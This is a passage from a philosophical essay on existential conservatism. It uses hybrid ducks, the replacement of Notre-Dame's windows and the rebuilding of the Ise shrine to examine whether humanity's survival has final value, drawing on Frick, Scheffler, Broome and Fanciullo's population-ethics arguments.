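Even then, the conservative is not consoled. She can be pleased that the York groundsel exists, but its arrival does not weaken her reason to keep the white-headed duck, because that reason never depended on the number of species. She had no conservative reason to create the groundsel, but once it existed, she had a reason to preserve it. It died out in the wild within a few decades, and conservationists reintroduced it in 2023 from seed that botanists had stored. Storing seed is a much less disputable way to preserve a species than editing a wolf,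 because the new plants descend from the old ones in the ordinary way.

The same reasoning gives hybrid ducks some protection. A few had already hatched in Spain before the British trials began, so the conservative can't treat them as merely possible. But if they counted as a new kind at all, that kind had almost no history, like Michelangelo's Eve when he had just finished her. The conservative could reasonably give it much less weight than the white-headed duck.

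A more troubling thought is that extinction is normal. The IAI essay repeats an estimate that 99.9 per cent of all species that have ever existed are extinct. But extinction is not part of being a species in the way that burning out is part of being one of Cohen's bonfires. A species that lasted another ten million years would be no less of a species, and nobody admires the white-headed duck for its eventual extinction. The essay also points out that a species' extinction may be inevitable even if its timing is not.

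### From ducks to people

The example of the white-headed duck shows that a species can outlast every member alive at a given time, and that it can disappear without any fall in numbers. Humanity might end this way too, if people gradually merged with some other kind of being or gave way to it over many generations. Something similar may have partly happened to the Neanderthals, since most people outside Africa carry a little of their DNA.

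People who argue that humanity should survive may just be loyal to their own side, but this suspicion doesn't apply to people who defend the white-headed duck. If they would still protect the duck from replacement by an equally good hybrid, they seem to value it as the particular thing it is. That is some evidence that such valuing is not just partiality, but only modest evidence, because many of them probably also care about variety or doubt that the hybrid would be as good.

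Many people care whether humanity continues, and Scheffler and Quigley can find reasons for preserving humanity in that attachment. White-headed ducks, as far as we know, don't care whether their species continues, so the case for preserving them can't draw on reasons of this kind. Our attachment strengthens the overall case for preserving humanity, but it also makes humanity a worse test of whether a kind has final value, because we can't easily set the attachment aside and judge whether other reasons remain.

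The cases differ even more in what we may do to keep a kind distinct. Governments shot ruddy ducks to stop them breeding with white-headed ducks, and nobody could defend treating people this way. People have a right not to be killed, and to decide whether to have children and with whom. Attempts to protect a human "stock" from mixture also have a vile history, which is why Animal Aid's phrase about blood purity is so uncomfortable. A conservative who accepts these rights can still think that something would be lost if humanity were replaced by an equally good kind of being. If this happened because millions of parents freely chose it, she could try to persuade them to choose differently, or refuse to help pay for the change, but she would have no right to force them to stop.

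## Notre-Dame and the Ise shrine: preserving buildings

Buildings let us examine the conservative reason without the complications of preserving people, because removing a window violates nobody's rights. They also provide a real example of the kind of exchange Cohen imagined. The fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019 destroyed the spire and most of the roof but spared the stained glass in the chapels along the south side of the nave. The French state has since removed six of those windows anyway to make room for new ones.

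### Six windows that survived a fire

The glass painter Alfred Gérente made the old windows in 1864, as part of the restoration directed by the architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc. They are grisailles, windows of mostly grey patterned glass with no figures. The painter Claire Tabouret designed the new ones, which show the biblical story of Pentecost, and the Simon-Marq workshop in Reims made them.

President Emmanuel Macron announced his approval of contemporary stained-glass windows for Notre-Dame on 8 December 2023, after a request from the archbishop of Paris, Laurent Ulrich, according to *Creation of contemporary stained-glass window*, by Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris, the public body in charge of the restoration. The national heritage commission, which only advises the government, voted unanimously in July 2024 against removing the old windows, because the restorers had taken Viollet-le-Duc's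 cathedral as the reference for all their other decisions. In June 2025 the commission "took note" of the government's wish to continue, but the culture ministry said this was not an endorsement, as Batinfo reports in *Contemporary stained glass windows for Notre Dame*.

Sites & Monuments, a heritage association, asked the Paris administrative court to annul the contract with Tabouret and the workshop. It argued that the public body could only carry out conservation and restoration, and that installing new windows was neither. The court rejected the challenge in November 2025 (Tribunal administratif de Paris, 2025). French law doesn't define conservation or restoration for listed buildings, and the judges concluded from the parliamentary debates that legislators had not meant to require a return to the cathedral's last appearance before the fire.

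After the regional prefect authorised the works in April 2026, the association went to court again, this time asking for a suspension. The Tribunal administratif de Paris (2026) refused on 19 May because the works were reversible. The new panels have the same format as the old ones and fit the existing stone and metal frames, so the old windows could go back. Sites & Monuments and its ally SOS Paris objected that this would be expensive and would take years of litigation, but the judge did not think that made the works irreversible. He did not decide whether the permit was lawful, and that question was still before the court later in May. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported that an appeal against the first judgment was also pending.

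Neither case stopped the work. Workers took out the old windows in the spring and began fitting the new ones in the autumn, according to ABC Color's *Las polémicas nuevas vidrieras de Notre Dame se darán a conocer* (2026), and Macron is due to attend the unveiling on 7 December 2026. Restorers in Marseille are repairing the old glass. Four of the windows will then go on display at Pierrefonds, a castle that Viollet-le-Duc rebuilt, and two at an architecture museum in Paris.

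### What the two sides want to keep

Macron's officials say the archbishop wanted the cathedral to bear a trace of the work that followed the fire. The restorers had made the interior look as it did before, so nothing in it would otherwise record what had happened. The officials add that the change affects less than 10 per cent of the glazing, and that the artist had to use traditional techniques and keep the neutral light. Tabouret argues in LiFO's *Τα νέα βιτρό της Claire Tabouret για τη Notre-Dame διχάζουν τη Γαλλία* that monuments can't simply be frozen in time and need a dialogue between their old and new layers.

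Rykner (2026), in *Vitraux de Notre-Dame*, calls the exchange vandalism and says the usual cost figure of 4 million euros is wrong. The contract itself was for about 3.7 million. Rykner edits an art magazine and organised a petition against the plan, which about 340,000 people signed. The European Conservative's *Stained glass windows of Notre Dame at the heart of controversy* quotes the reasons he gave in 2023: the old windows have great heritage value, withstood the fire, belong to a coherent whole, and are protected by law.

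Another proposal from the opponents is more interesting for a conservative about value. Julien Lacaze, the president of Sites & Monuments, pointed out that the new windows could go in parts of the cathedral that have none, as Do Rzeczy reports in *Francuski sąd rozstrzyga spór o katedrę Notre-Dame*. This is like carving the second statue from fresh stone. The archbishop would get his trace of the fire and Tabouret her new layer, without anyone having to give up the old windows. Tabouret's argument supports adding something to the cathedral, but removing an existing layer needs more justification. Perhaps a Pentecost sequence would work only in the chapels. If so, the choice is between the old windows and the new ones, and conservatism gives a reason to keep the old ones.

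But the petition isn't much evidence that people accept such a reason. Many of its supporters presumably think the new windows are worse, and a maximiser who agreed with them would sign too. The dispute would test conservatism only if someone thought Tabouret's windows were slightly better and that we should still leave Gérente's in place. The new windows also have a different kind of value from the old ones, since they tell a story, so O'Brien's doubts about All Souls apply here too.

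It is also unclear what the exchange destroys. Gérente's glass will survive, and visitors to a museum may well see it better than they could in a chapel. But the exchange breaks up the single design formed by Viollet-le-Duc's architecture and the glass made for it. A conservative has little to complain about unless that design bears value as well as the panes. If it does, something valuable has ended, or at least been interrupted, since someone could put the windows back. As with the frozen duck cells, an interruption is a smaller loss than destruction, but it is still a loss to anyone who visits in the meantime.

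Reinstalling the old windows would raise the problem of the lost *Poetics* again. Suppose a court ordered it in ten years. Tabouret's windows would then be the existing ones, and Gérente's would be gone from the building. Existential conservatism would therefore give us a reason to resist the order, even though most of the people who signed the petition would probably be delighted by it.

### A shrine that is always new

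The inner and outer shrines at Ise, in central Japan, are among the holiest places in Shinto. About every twenty years, carpenters build new sanctuaries to the same design, in cypress, on empty plots beside the old buildings. Priests carry the sacred objects across at night. The old buildings stand for a while longer before workers take them down, and timber from them goes to other shrines. The custom dates from the late seventh century. The sixty-second rebuilding was in 2013, and the next is due in 2033.

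The buildings at Ise are therefore very young, but people commonly describe the shrine as more than 1,300 years old. They can say both because they take the shrine to survive through the form of its buildings, the craft of making them and the rite of renewal. The twenty-year interval helps preserve the craft, since a carpenter can learn at one rebuilding and teach at the next.

Existential conservatism has some trouble with the rebuilding at Ise. Every twenty years, people there take down a beautiful building that could stand longer with repairs and replace it with another that is no better. If the building has final value, there is a reason not to do this. Cohen could say that a sanctuary at Ise, like a bonfire, is by nature temporary. He could also say that the thing worth preserving is the shrine, which needs new buildings to last.

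The second answer seems better. If conservators offered to seal the present sanctuary in a clear resin that would preserve every board for ten thousand years, on condition that nobody built another, they would keep all of the material but end the practice. I doubt that many worshippers would regard this as saving the shrine. Worshippers would surely also refuse a slightly more beautiful design for 2033, and that refusal looks just like Cohen's bias. They want to keep a particular thing even when something better could replace it, but keeping it doesn't require keeping any particular wood.

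Civil wars stopped the rebuilding of the Ise shrine for more than a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and details of the buildings have changed over time. People resumed the work from records and what remained of the craft, and hardly anyone now says that the present shrine is a replica of one that ceased to exist in the Middle Ages. So the practice can apparently survive a long gap, as long as somebody is able and willing to take it up again.

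Notre-Dame has parts like this too. Its roof is made of new oak, and carpenters hewed many of the beams by hand to match the medieval frame. Few people think the cathedral ceased to exist in 2019. Once the old timber had burned, people could save only the form and the craft. The six windows were different because the original glass was still there.

### Two charters

Two international statements by conservators suggest different views of what a building is. A congress of architects and conservation specialists drew up one of them, the Venice Charter, in 1964. Article 9 requires restoration to respect original material. Article 8 allows the removal of sculpture, painting or decoration integral to a monument only if there is no other way to preserve these items, and Article 11 requires respect for the valid contributions of every period. Opponents of the new windows relied on all three articles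 in court. They lost partly because the charter has no direct effect in French law, so the ruling left open whether they had read it correctly.

Removing the old windows probably violated Article 8 of the charter, because they were in no danger where they were. A representative of the French presidency claimed that replacing them in no way weakened the charter's principles, and cited the care taken with the old glass, according to El Espectador's *Polémica en Notre Dame por el reemplazo de vitrales originales*. That care is welcome, but it doesn't meet Article 8's condition for removal.

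Viollet-le-Duc thought that restoring a building could mean giving it a completeness it had never had, whereas the charter requires restorers to stop where conjecture begins. Some of his work at Notre-Dame would have broken that rule, yet Article 11 now protects the results, and in a hundred years it may protect Tabouret's windows too. This resembles Cohen's view of the pyramids, that we can have reason to preserve something without having any reason to be glad of how it came about.

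The experts who met at Nara, in Japan, in 1994 reaffirmed the Venice Charter but thought that judgments of authenticity had to depend on the building's culture. Their Nara Document on Authenticity allows such judgments to draw on form and design, use and function, traditions and techniques, and setting and spirit, as well as on materials. At Hōryūji, a temple near Nara, carpenters have repaired the buildings for some 1,300 years while keeping many of the original timbers, so it would be too simple to conclude that the Japanese care about form and Europeans about matter.

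| | New windows at Notre-Dame | Rebuilding at Ise |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Charter, read strictly | Against, because the old windows could have stayed safely in place | A series of copies, because none of the original material remains |
| Nara Document | No clear answer | Authentic, because the form, craft and rite continue |

The strict reading of the Venice Charter may be unfair to Ise, since the charter leaves each country to apply the principles within its own traditions. The Nara Document gives no clear answer about Notre-Dame. The archbishop can appeal to use, because the building is a working church, and to technique, because Simon-Marq's methods are traditional. The opponents can appeal to material and design. But rebuilding the shrine at Ise can be defended as the way it lasts, while replacing the chapel windows at Notre-Dame can't, because neither side can point to an established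 custom of renewing them.

### Whether history makes a thing irreplaceable

Both disputes involve history. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that historically significant things are worth valuing because they connect us with the past, and that in many cases something else could give us the same connection. He therefore rejects a view many people would hold, that because a new window can't be a window from 1864, history makes old things hard to replace.

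Historical value limits what can replace an object, but it doesn't by itself make replacement impossible, even for something that seems irreplaceable, like a ring that belonged to your father. If he had two identical rings and wore them on alternate days for forty years, and you lost one but your sister gave you the other, you may have lost nothing that mattered about the first, though a ring from a shop would not be an adequate replacement.

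Matthes's view also makes preservation less basic than Cohen thought. He argues that we have reason to preserve valuable things because we have reason to engage with them in suitable ways, for example by looking at a painting or playing a sport. He thinks there would be no reason to preserve the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it again. This makes the museum at Pierrefonds a reasonable compromise, since people will still be able to see the glass. An opponent could reply that the suitable way to engage with a chapel window is to stand in the chapel. Matthes's view also explains Ise quite well. He counts the tea ceremony among the things we value for their history, and a rite can connect people with the past even when everything they touch is new.

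One of his objections is that Cohen restricted the conservative bias to things with intrinsic value. Your father's ring matters because of its relation to your father. If that makes its value extrinsic, Cohen's principle doesn't apply to the ring, even though heirlooms are among the things people are least willing to exchange.

Nebel thinks a small change to the principle answers this. If conservatism protects final value, which can come from a thing's relations, as with Princess Diana's dress, it protects the ring too. He notes that Frick reads Cohen the same way. This seems to me to fully answer the objection about scope, but it doesn't show that heirlooms are irreplaceable. Nebel's own example of losing one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another suggests that they can sometimes be replaced.

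Tenen (2022) argues in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* that final value and irreplaceability can each occur without the other. You might value hearing a song on the radio for its own sake and be content to hear it again later instead. Candace may value a ring from her partner's grandmother only for her partner's sake, yet if she loses it, no other ring will do. A conservative who wants to show that humanity shouldn't be replaced therefore needs to show more than that it has final value.

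Historical value could be a rival to conservatism or one of its grounds. It is a rival when it explains a case on its own. If Gérente's windows are better than Tabouret's once we count their history, Sass's maximiser will want to keep them too. If Tabouret's are still better, keeping the old ones would require a further reason.

History might still be a source of that further reason. We saw that we have much less reason to spare Michelangelo's Eve when he has only just finished her, which suggests that the conservative reason grows as a thing acquires a past. On this view, Gérente's window would have a larger Δ than Tabouret's, which would explain why it could be right to put the old windows back. But history would then count twice, once in the value of the window and again in the reason not to exchange it. A conservative could say that the value concerns how good it is to have an old window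 and the reason concerns how we should treat one, but she would need to explain why age should matter to both.

### Humanity as a shrine

Humanity replaces all its members in little more than a century, so it is more like Ise than like a statue. If humanity is like the shrine, it lasts through the arrival of new people, which helps the conservative explain why ordinary turnover isn't the kind of replacement she regrets. The shrine's form might correspond to the human body and mind, its craft to the skills and languages that people pass on, and its rite to the raising of children.

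History adds less to the case for preserving humanity than one might expect. Living people are connected with humanity's long past, but good successors could keep our libraries, learn our languages, and perhaps understand that past better than we do. If what matters is that someone can engage with it, we have strong reason to leave good records and weaker reason to survive.

The comparison also fails in several ways, most importantly because a plank at Ise matters mainly for its place in the shrine, while each person matters for their own sake. The shrine loses nothing important when a plank is replaced, but a death is a loss even if humanity lasts for another million years. It would also be wrong to use people as builders use timber. Rebuilding the shrine justifies felling cypress trees, but the survival of humanity wouldn't justify forcing anyone to have a child.

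Humanity also has no builders apart from its own members. After the civil wars, people could still read the shrine's records and cut the wood. If humanity stopped renewing itself for 120 years, nobody would be left to start again. A forest is a closer comparison in this respect, because it regrows without builders.

Unlike parents, the carpenters have a design to follow. If someone proposed a steel sanctuary for 2033, the priests could say with some authority that it wouldn't be the shrine. Parents don't try to produce copies of themselves, and people have changed a good deal since the first human beings. We have no design for humanity that would show which further changes it could survive.

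At Ise, it doesn't seem to matter much who the carpenters are, as long as they have learned the craft and respect the rite. If humanity is a practice like this, other kinds of beings who learned it from us might be able to continue it, even if they seemed to be replacing us. If humanity is more like a family, they could not continue it, however well they had learned. The example of Ise doesn't settle which view is right, because everyone who has rebuilt the shrine so far has been human.

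## A last generation without children: Frick's argument from humanity's own value

Suppose that everyone now alive freely and separately decides to have no more children, and nobody later regrets it. They store what they will need for the decades when there are no young people to grow food or nurse the sick, and they live out their full lives in comfort. In a little over a century the last of them dies peacefully, and nothing like us ever exists again.

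It is hard to find anyone this harms. Nobody dies early, and the children who might have been born never exist to miss anything. The last generation might suffer from knowing that nobody will come after them. Scheffler thought people would suffer like this if everyone became infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, because many of their activities would seem pointless. But the last generation chooses its ending, while the people in the novel lose something they wanted. If the last generation stays cheerful to the end, Torres's view implies that nothing bad has happened. Many people will still feel that something has been lost, though it isn't obvious what.

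### Counting the missing lives

One answer is that we lose all the lives people would otherwise have lived. Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit gave early versions of this argument in the 1970s and 1980s. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, calls it the Argument from Additional Lives and rejects it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives people will live.
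2. Each additional happy life makes the world better.
3. We have moral reason to make the world better.
4. So we have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives for longer.

A "happy" life here means one worth living. The argument also assumes that all else is equal, which sets aside the possibility that more humans would mean much more animal suffering.

Suppose we can choose between two histories. In the first, 100 billion people live in a single century and then humanity ends. In the second, one billion people live in each of a hundred centuries. Everyone has an equally good life of the same length, with plenty of food and space. Since both histories contain 100 billion happy lives, the Argument from Additional Lives gives us no reason to prefer either. If the single century contained 101 billion people, the argument would imply that we should prefer it. Yet most people would surely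 want humanity to have the hundred centuries. Frick's own version, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns presents it in *‘Humanity’*, has many trillions of people living either all at once or over a much longer period.

Doubling the world's population for the next century would add about as many lives as humanity surviving an extra century at its present size. Someone who wanted humanity to survive only for the sake of additional lives should want both equally. Mogensen observes that most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at any one time.

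A defender of the argument can say that only so many people can live at once, so in practice we can add far more lives by lasting longer. This explains why someone who cares about additional lives would want to prevent extinction, but it doesn't explain why we prefer the longer history when the totals are equal. A better reply is that a long history gives people time to build on earlier work. A hundred centuries of science might achieve much more than one very crowded century, and perhaps that explains the preference. If we stipulate that both histories produce the same discoveries and equally good art, many people would probably still prefer the longer one, but less strongly, and it is harder to be confident about a reaction to such an artificial case.

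People who prefer the long history to the crowded century may just dislike the thought of a universe with nobody in it. If so, they should be as happy with fifty centuries of human beings followed by fifty centuries of other beings whose lives are just as good as with human beings throughout. Their preference is fairly good evidence that people care about more than additional lives, but much weaker evidence that they value humanity itself, because a dislike of an empty universe would also explain it.

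### From final value to survival

Frick's own answer is that humanity has final value, and that anyone who appreciates this value will want humanity to continue. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Humanity has final value because of its unusual capacities, such as those for language, moral thought, art and science.
2. If a thing with final value can last for a long time when we take care of it, the fitting response to its value includes wanting it to last.
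3. This response needn't include wanting there to be more things of the same kind.
4. So we have reason to want humanity to last and to help it do so, whether or not additional happy lives make the world better.

The second step is close to Cohen's thought about cherishing a Tintoretto. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that this step doesn't fit concerts or sensory experiences, which can't last in the same way. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, he therefore limits the claim to things like persons, objects, species and languages. He suggests that we should cherish these things, but only savour a concert. This gives him an answer to the problem of the warm bath, which existential conservatism seemed to imply that we should prolong.

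The third step explains why the crowded century is no substitute for the long history. Frick refers to T. M. Scanlon's distinction between values we should promote and values we should respect and protect where we find them. Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it. She needn't want ten more Celtic languages or care much whether Welsh has one million speakers or two. If humanity is similar, we can want it to last for a hundred centuries without wanting it to be as large as possible in any of them.

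The first step is open to doubt, because individual people use language and make art, and it isn't obvious that humanity as a whole does anything more. But some of the capacities on Frick's list, such as a sense of history, seem to depend on connections between generations. He imagines separate generations of human beings, each starting from scratch and never learning that there was an earlier one. He thinks the species would survive, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

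Scheffler similarly holds, in a passage Crocker (2021) quotes on his blog, that humanity survives only through a chain of generations, with familiar causal connections between each one and the next. It isn't enough that human beings exist at some time in the future. We can test this by changing the long history so that each of its hundred centuries contains a billion people who know nothing of any others. The preference for it over the crowded century then seems much weaker. This is some evidence that people want something continuous to last, and wouldn't be satisfied merely by human beings existing in every century.

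Frick says he takes no stand on how strong our reasons to ensure humanity's survival are, or on exactly what they are reasons to do. So his argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the last generation has some reason to keep humanity going, and that people who see no loss in its ending have missed something. It doesn't show that anyone in that generation acts wrongly by having no children, and it certainly doesn't show that others may force them to have children. He adds that this is a reason to keep humanity flourishing, so it may not apply to a future in which people's lives are wretched.

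### Whether one more person makes the world better

Few people think that a couple who decide against having a child have made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this view by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls it the intuition of neutrality and defines it as the view that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. He thinks the intuition covers a wide range of lives, but not miserable ones, which do make the world worse.

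Broome considers the explanation that the world already has too many people, and that each new one leaves less for everyone else. But existing people use resources too, and we work hard to keep them alive. We seem to care about existing people without caring in the same way about adding more. When governments make roads safer, they save people who will have children and grandchildren. The total well-being of these descendants will usually be much greater than that of the people saved, yet economists who put a value on road safety leave it out. Broome knew of only one exception, in a theoretical paper.

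The intuition makes the childless generation puzzling. In a later paper, *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome describes extinction as merely an extreme fall in population. If such falls are neither good nor bad, it seems extinction shouldn't be bad either. Yet Broome notes that many people who find the intuition attractive also think extinction would be very bad.

Frick can accept both judgments. Neutrality is about adding a person when everything else stays the same. In a world of eight billion people, one more child makes no difference to whether humanity lasts, so the only reason to create her would be her happiness, and according to the neutrality intuition that is not a reason. When nobody else is having children, everything else does not stay the same, because humanity will end unless some people have them. The value of humanity then gives people a reason to have children.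 This is probably the most attractive feature of Frick's view, since it explains why it would matter so much if everyone stopped having children, even though it matters little whether any particular couple has them.

Broome rejects the intuition of neutrality, but this doesn't commit him to the Argument from Additional Lives. He thinks there is a single level of well-being at which adding a person is neutral, and that we don't yet know where it is. If it is high, many lives worth living would fall below it, and adding them would make the world worse. So he can't be sure whether the absence of future people would be good or bad, though he is inclined to think it would be bad.

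### How a neutral addition can cancel a loss

Broome's main objection is that neutrality is "greedy". As with the paper lantern, neutrality has to mean that a world with an extra person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world without her. If the two worlds were equally good, we would have to say that it makes no difference how happy she is. Broome compares this to the choice of a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who could stay in France with his mother or join the Free French in Britain. These options are so different that perhaps neither is better, though it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

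Mogensen illustrates greedy neutrality with two people called Afryea and Beom-seok. The numbers show how well their lives go.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same people exist in both and in C they have more total well-being, shared equally. So C is not worse than A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But C differs from A only in that Afryea is worse off and Beom-seok has been added, which is supposedly neutral. A bad change and a neutral change have therefore together produced an outcome that isn't worse.

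This undermines much of the practical appeal of neutrality, which seemed to let us ignore changes in population. Harvard University's *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, a report of a talk, describes the danger that greedy neutrality would keep us from assessing any policy that affects how many people will exist. For example, if climate change shortened many lives but also led to extra births, we might be unable to say that it made things worse.

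Frick replies that we should give up the principle that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall. He thinks neutrality is most plausible if the two populations are on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense. Things on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose Sartre's student finds that the boat to Britain costs ten francs more than he expected. Going is now slightly worse than it was, but this doesn't make staying the better choice. If adding a person is neutral in this way, rather than like adding zero, we should expect that adding a person while causing some loss won't always make things worse overall.

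The comparison works well for small losses, but neutrality can also keep large losses from making an outcome worse. Suppose Afryea has 100 in A and B, and Beom-seok has 1 in B. If each of them has 51 in C, then C is better than B and so not worse than A, even though Afryea has lost almost half of her well-being. It is much harder to accept that a loss this large doesn't make C worse than A.

Mogensen reports that Frick adopted a different view in 2022, that the ranking of outcomes can depend on which ones are available. If we can choose only between A and C, A is better, so adding Beom-seok doesn't cancel Afryea's loss. If B is also available, B is worse than A, because choosing B would be unjust to Beom-seok when he could have had 4. Mogensen objects that these outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing them. Then no injustice would make B worse, and the original argument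 would apply again.

### Whether neutrality cancels humanity's value too

Mogensen uses D and E to show that greedy neutrality can swallow up good things as well as bad ones. E differs from A only by including Beom-seok, whose life is worth living, so E is not better than A. E is better than D, because the same people have more well-being in E and share it equally. So D can't be better than A, even though Afryea is better off in D. Mogensen suspects that neutrality could swallow up the value of humanity's survival in the same way, because humanity can't survive without adding many people.

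We can see how this might happen by comparing three futures:

- **Stop.** The last generation has no children.
- **Continue.** Another billion people live, each with a well-being of 50, and humanity lasts as long as they do.
- **Scatter.** The same billion people live, each with a well-being of 60, but in isolated groups that know nothing of one another or of the past, so that humanity in Frick's sense has ended.

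Suppose the extra 10 units for each of a billion people outweigh the loss of humanity. Then Scatter is better than Continue. But Scatter differs from Stop only in containing additional lives worth living, so by neutrality it is not better than Stop. Therefore, Continue is not better than Stop either. Even assuming that humanity's survival is valuable and that everyone's life would go well, we can't say that it would be better for humanity to continue.

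Frick could say that no gain in well-being would make Scatter better than Continue. But this would make humanity's value extraordinarily weighty, which goes well beyond anything he argues for. He could instead limit his claim that adding people is neutral. He says he is committed only to additions being neutral in many situations and at many levels of well-being, not to every pair of populations of different sizes being on a par. Perhaps additions are not neutral when the alternative is that nobody exists. But he leaves open when a larger population is better, and making an exception only for extinction would look like assuming the answer.

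The best reply is probably to give up the claim that survival is better overall and keep the claim that we have reason to want it. Frick's question was whether there is any moral reason to ensure humanity's survival. Cohen thought we could have reason to keep a college even when replacing it would bring about more value, and Frick can similarly say that the fitting response to humanity doesn't depend on how whole outcomes rank. Broome himself allows that neutrality may be defensible as a view about what we ought to do, even if it fails as a view about goodness. But a government deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction would want to know how much worse extinction would be, and on this reply, Frick's argument may not show that it would be worse at all.

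### The Sphinx and the forest

Finneron-Burns objects to the third step of Frick's argument, the claim that we can respond properly to a thing's final value without wanting more instances of it. She thinks this is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza. We can want it to last without wanting anyone to build another, and it may be more valuable because there is only one. But she asks what the "instances" are when we apply the claim to human beings.

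If the claim is about individual people, it means that we can respect the value of humans without wanting more of them. But all humans die, so if we create no more of them, humanity goes extinct. Respecting the value of humans would then be compatible with letting humanity go extinct. Frick told Finneron-Burns that he doesn't intend this conclusion.

If the valuable thing is humanity, it is hard to see what a further instance would be, since people living on several different planets would still make up one humanity in the ordinary sense of the word. We can want humanity to last without wanting a second one, but this doesn't settle whether we should want more people. Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. Someone who wants a forest to last has to want new trees, because the old ones will die, even if she doesn't want more forests.

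Frick should accept the comparison. The forester has reason to plant because the forest needs new trees, and this reason doesn't get stronger with every extra tree she could fit in. If ten thousand trees keep the forest healthy, she can replace the dead ones for a thousand years without ever having a reason to aim for twenty thousand. Similarly, Frick can say that we have reason to create enough people for humanity to last and flourish, and that adding more is neutral. These are the two claims he needs to prefer the long history to the crowded century. So the objection shows that he has to take humanity, and not just human beings, as the bearer of value, but it doesn't show that his argument fails.

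The reply leaves it unclear how many people are enough. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. A total utilitarian would think this better than extinction if the survivors' lives were worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would wonder what the point was, and she concludes that humanity would be over even though two humans were left. The vagueness about numbers is not a serious problem for Frick, because we can tell that two trees are too few for a forest and ten thousand are plenty, even though there may be no exact number at which a forest begins.

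A more serious difference between people and trees is that we don't usually plant a tree for its own sake. If the last generation had children only to keep humanity going, it might seem to be using them. But a child whose parents hoped to continue a family or a tradition isn't wronged if they also love her and she has a good life. It would be wrong to treat her afterwards as though her only purpose were to have children herself. Frick's argument doesn't support this, because it leaves open what people must do for humanity's sake.

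Some people may think a larger forest is better than a smaller one, and they could say the same about humanity. If they are right, humanity's value would give us some reason to increase its numbers. Frick could accept that size sometimes matters, as it might for a language with so few speakers that nobody writes in it any more. But he has to deny that doubling the population is always as good a way of responding to humanity's value as helping humanity last twice as long.

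### Caring about humanity and its being worth caring about

Scheffler also thinks we should want humanity to continue for reasons other than the good of future people, but most of his reasons come from things we already care about. According to Greaves, he objects that a broadly utilitarian account makes concern for future generations look entirely like a moral duty, motivated by sympathy. He offers four further kinds of reason:

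- **Interest.** Much of what we do is worth doing partly because people will live after us. Research into a disease may be an example, if a cure is a century away.
- **Love.** Many of us love humanity and would be sorry to see it end.
- **Valuation.** We value things such as music and scholarship, and they will last only if there are people to carry them on.
- **Reciprocity.** Later generations depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them to continue much of what gives our lives value.

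These reasons apply to most people now alive, and they make Scheffler's case easier to accept than Frick's. We can see that a historian has reason to want future readers without deciding whether humanity has final value. But these reasons also rely on attitudinal conservatism, so they share its main weakness. If everyone in the last generation has stopped caring about humanity and about anything that needs future people, it is hard to see how their attachments could give them a reason to continue humanity. Frick can say that humanity is still worth preserving and that they have failed to appreciate its value.

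In *Attachment and Axiology*, a chapter of his book, Scheffler describes his approach as "predominantly attachment-based", and he allows that beneficence, or concern for people's good, has some role when properly understood. But if adding people is neutral, beneficence won't easily supply a reason to create them. The reasons of love may also lead back to Frick's argument from humanity's own value. Greaves asked why we should love humanity, and a natural answer is that its capacities and history make it worth loving. Humanity would be worth loving for these reasons whether or not anyone loved it.

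The four kinds of reason also differ in what would satisfy them. A historian who wants readers, or a musician who wants people to go on playing Bach, could be content with successors who read history or played Bach well. Someone who loves humanity could also welcome such successors, but would still have a reason to want some people in the last generation to have children.

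## Futures with many bad lives: how much humanity's own value can outweigh

The last generation in Frick's case could expect any children they had to live well. In a different case, some of their descendants would have lives so bad that it would be better for them never to be born. If humanity has final value, perhaps this value could justify carrying on despite some lives like these, but it isn't clear how many. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that people who believe in such a value can't give a satisfactory answer, and that this should make us suspicious of the idea that humanity has it.

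Fanciullo argues against any view on which humanity's continued existence matters for something besides the welfare of future people. Such views include Frick's, part of Scheffler's, and Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard's view that ending humanity would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations. Fanciullo prefers to count only welfare, so that a future is better than extinction if and only if its total welfare is positive. By extinction he means a peaceful end without successors.

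### Changing one life at a time

If every future life would be miserable, with no chance of improvement, extinction would be better. Fanciullo expects almost everyone who believes in humanity's value to agree, and to think the same if every life would be just barely not worth living. But if every life would be just barely worth living, he thinks it would be better for humanity to continue. We can get from this future to the one where every life is barely not worth living by changing one life at a time, and compare each future along the way with extinction.

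Fanciullo has indefinitely many lives in mind and gives no numbers, but the series is easier to follow with 1,000 lives. Suppose each good life is worth 1, each bad life is worth −1, humanity's continued existence is worth 100, and extinction scores 0. With b bad lives, total welfare is 1,000 − 2b, and adding the value of humanity's existence gives the future a score of 1,100 − 2b.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Score with humanity's value |
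|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 451 | 549 | −98 | 2 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

Someone who counts only welfare will prefer extinction if at least 501 of the 1,000 lives are bad. If they also add 100 for the value of humanity itself, they will prefer that humanity continue with up to 549 bad lives, even though the bad lives then outnumber the good by 98.

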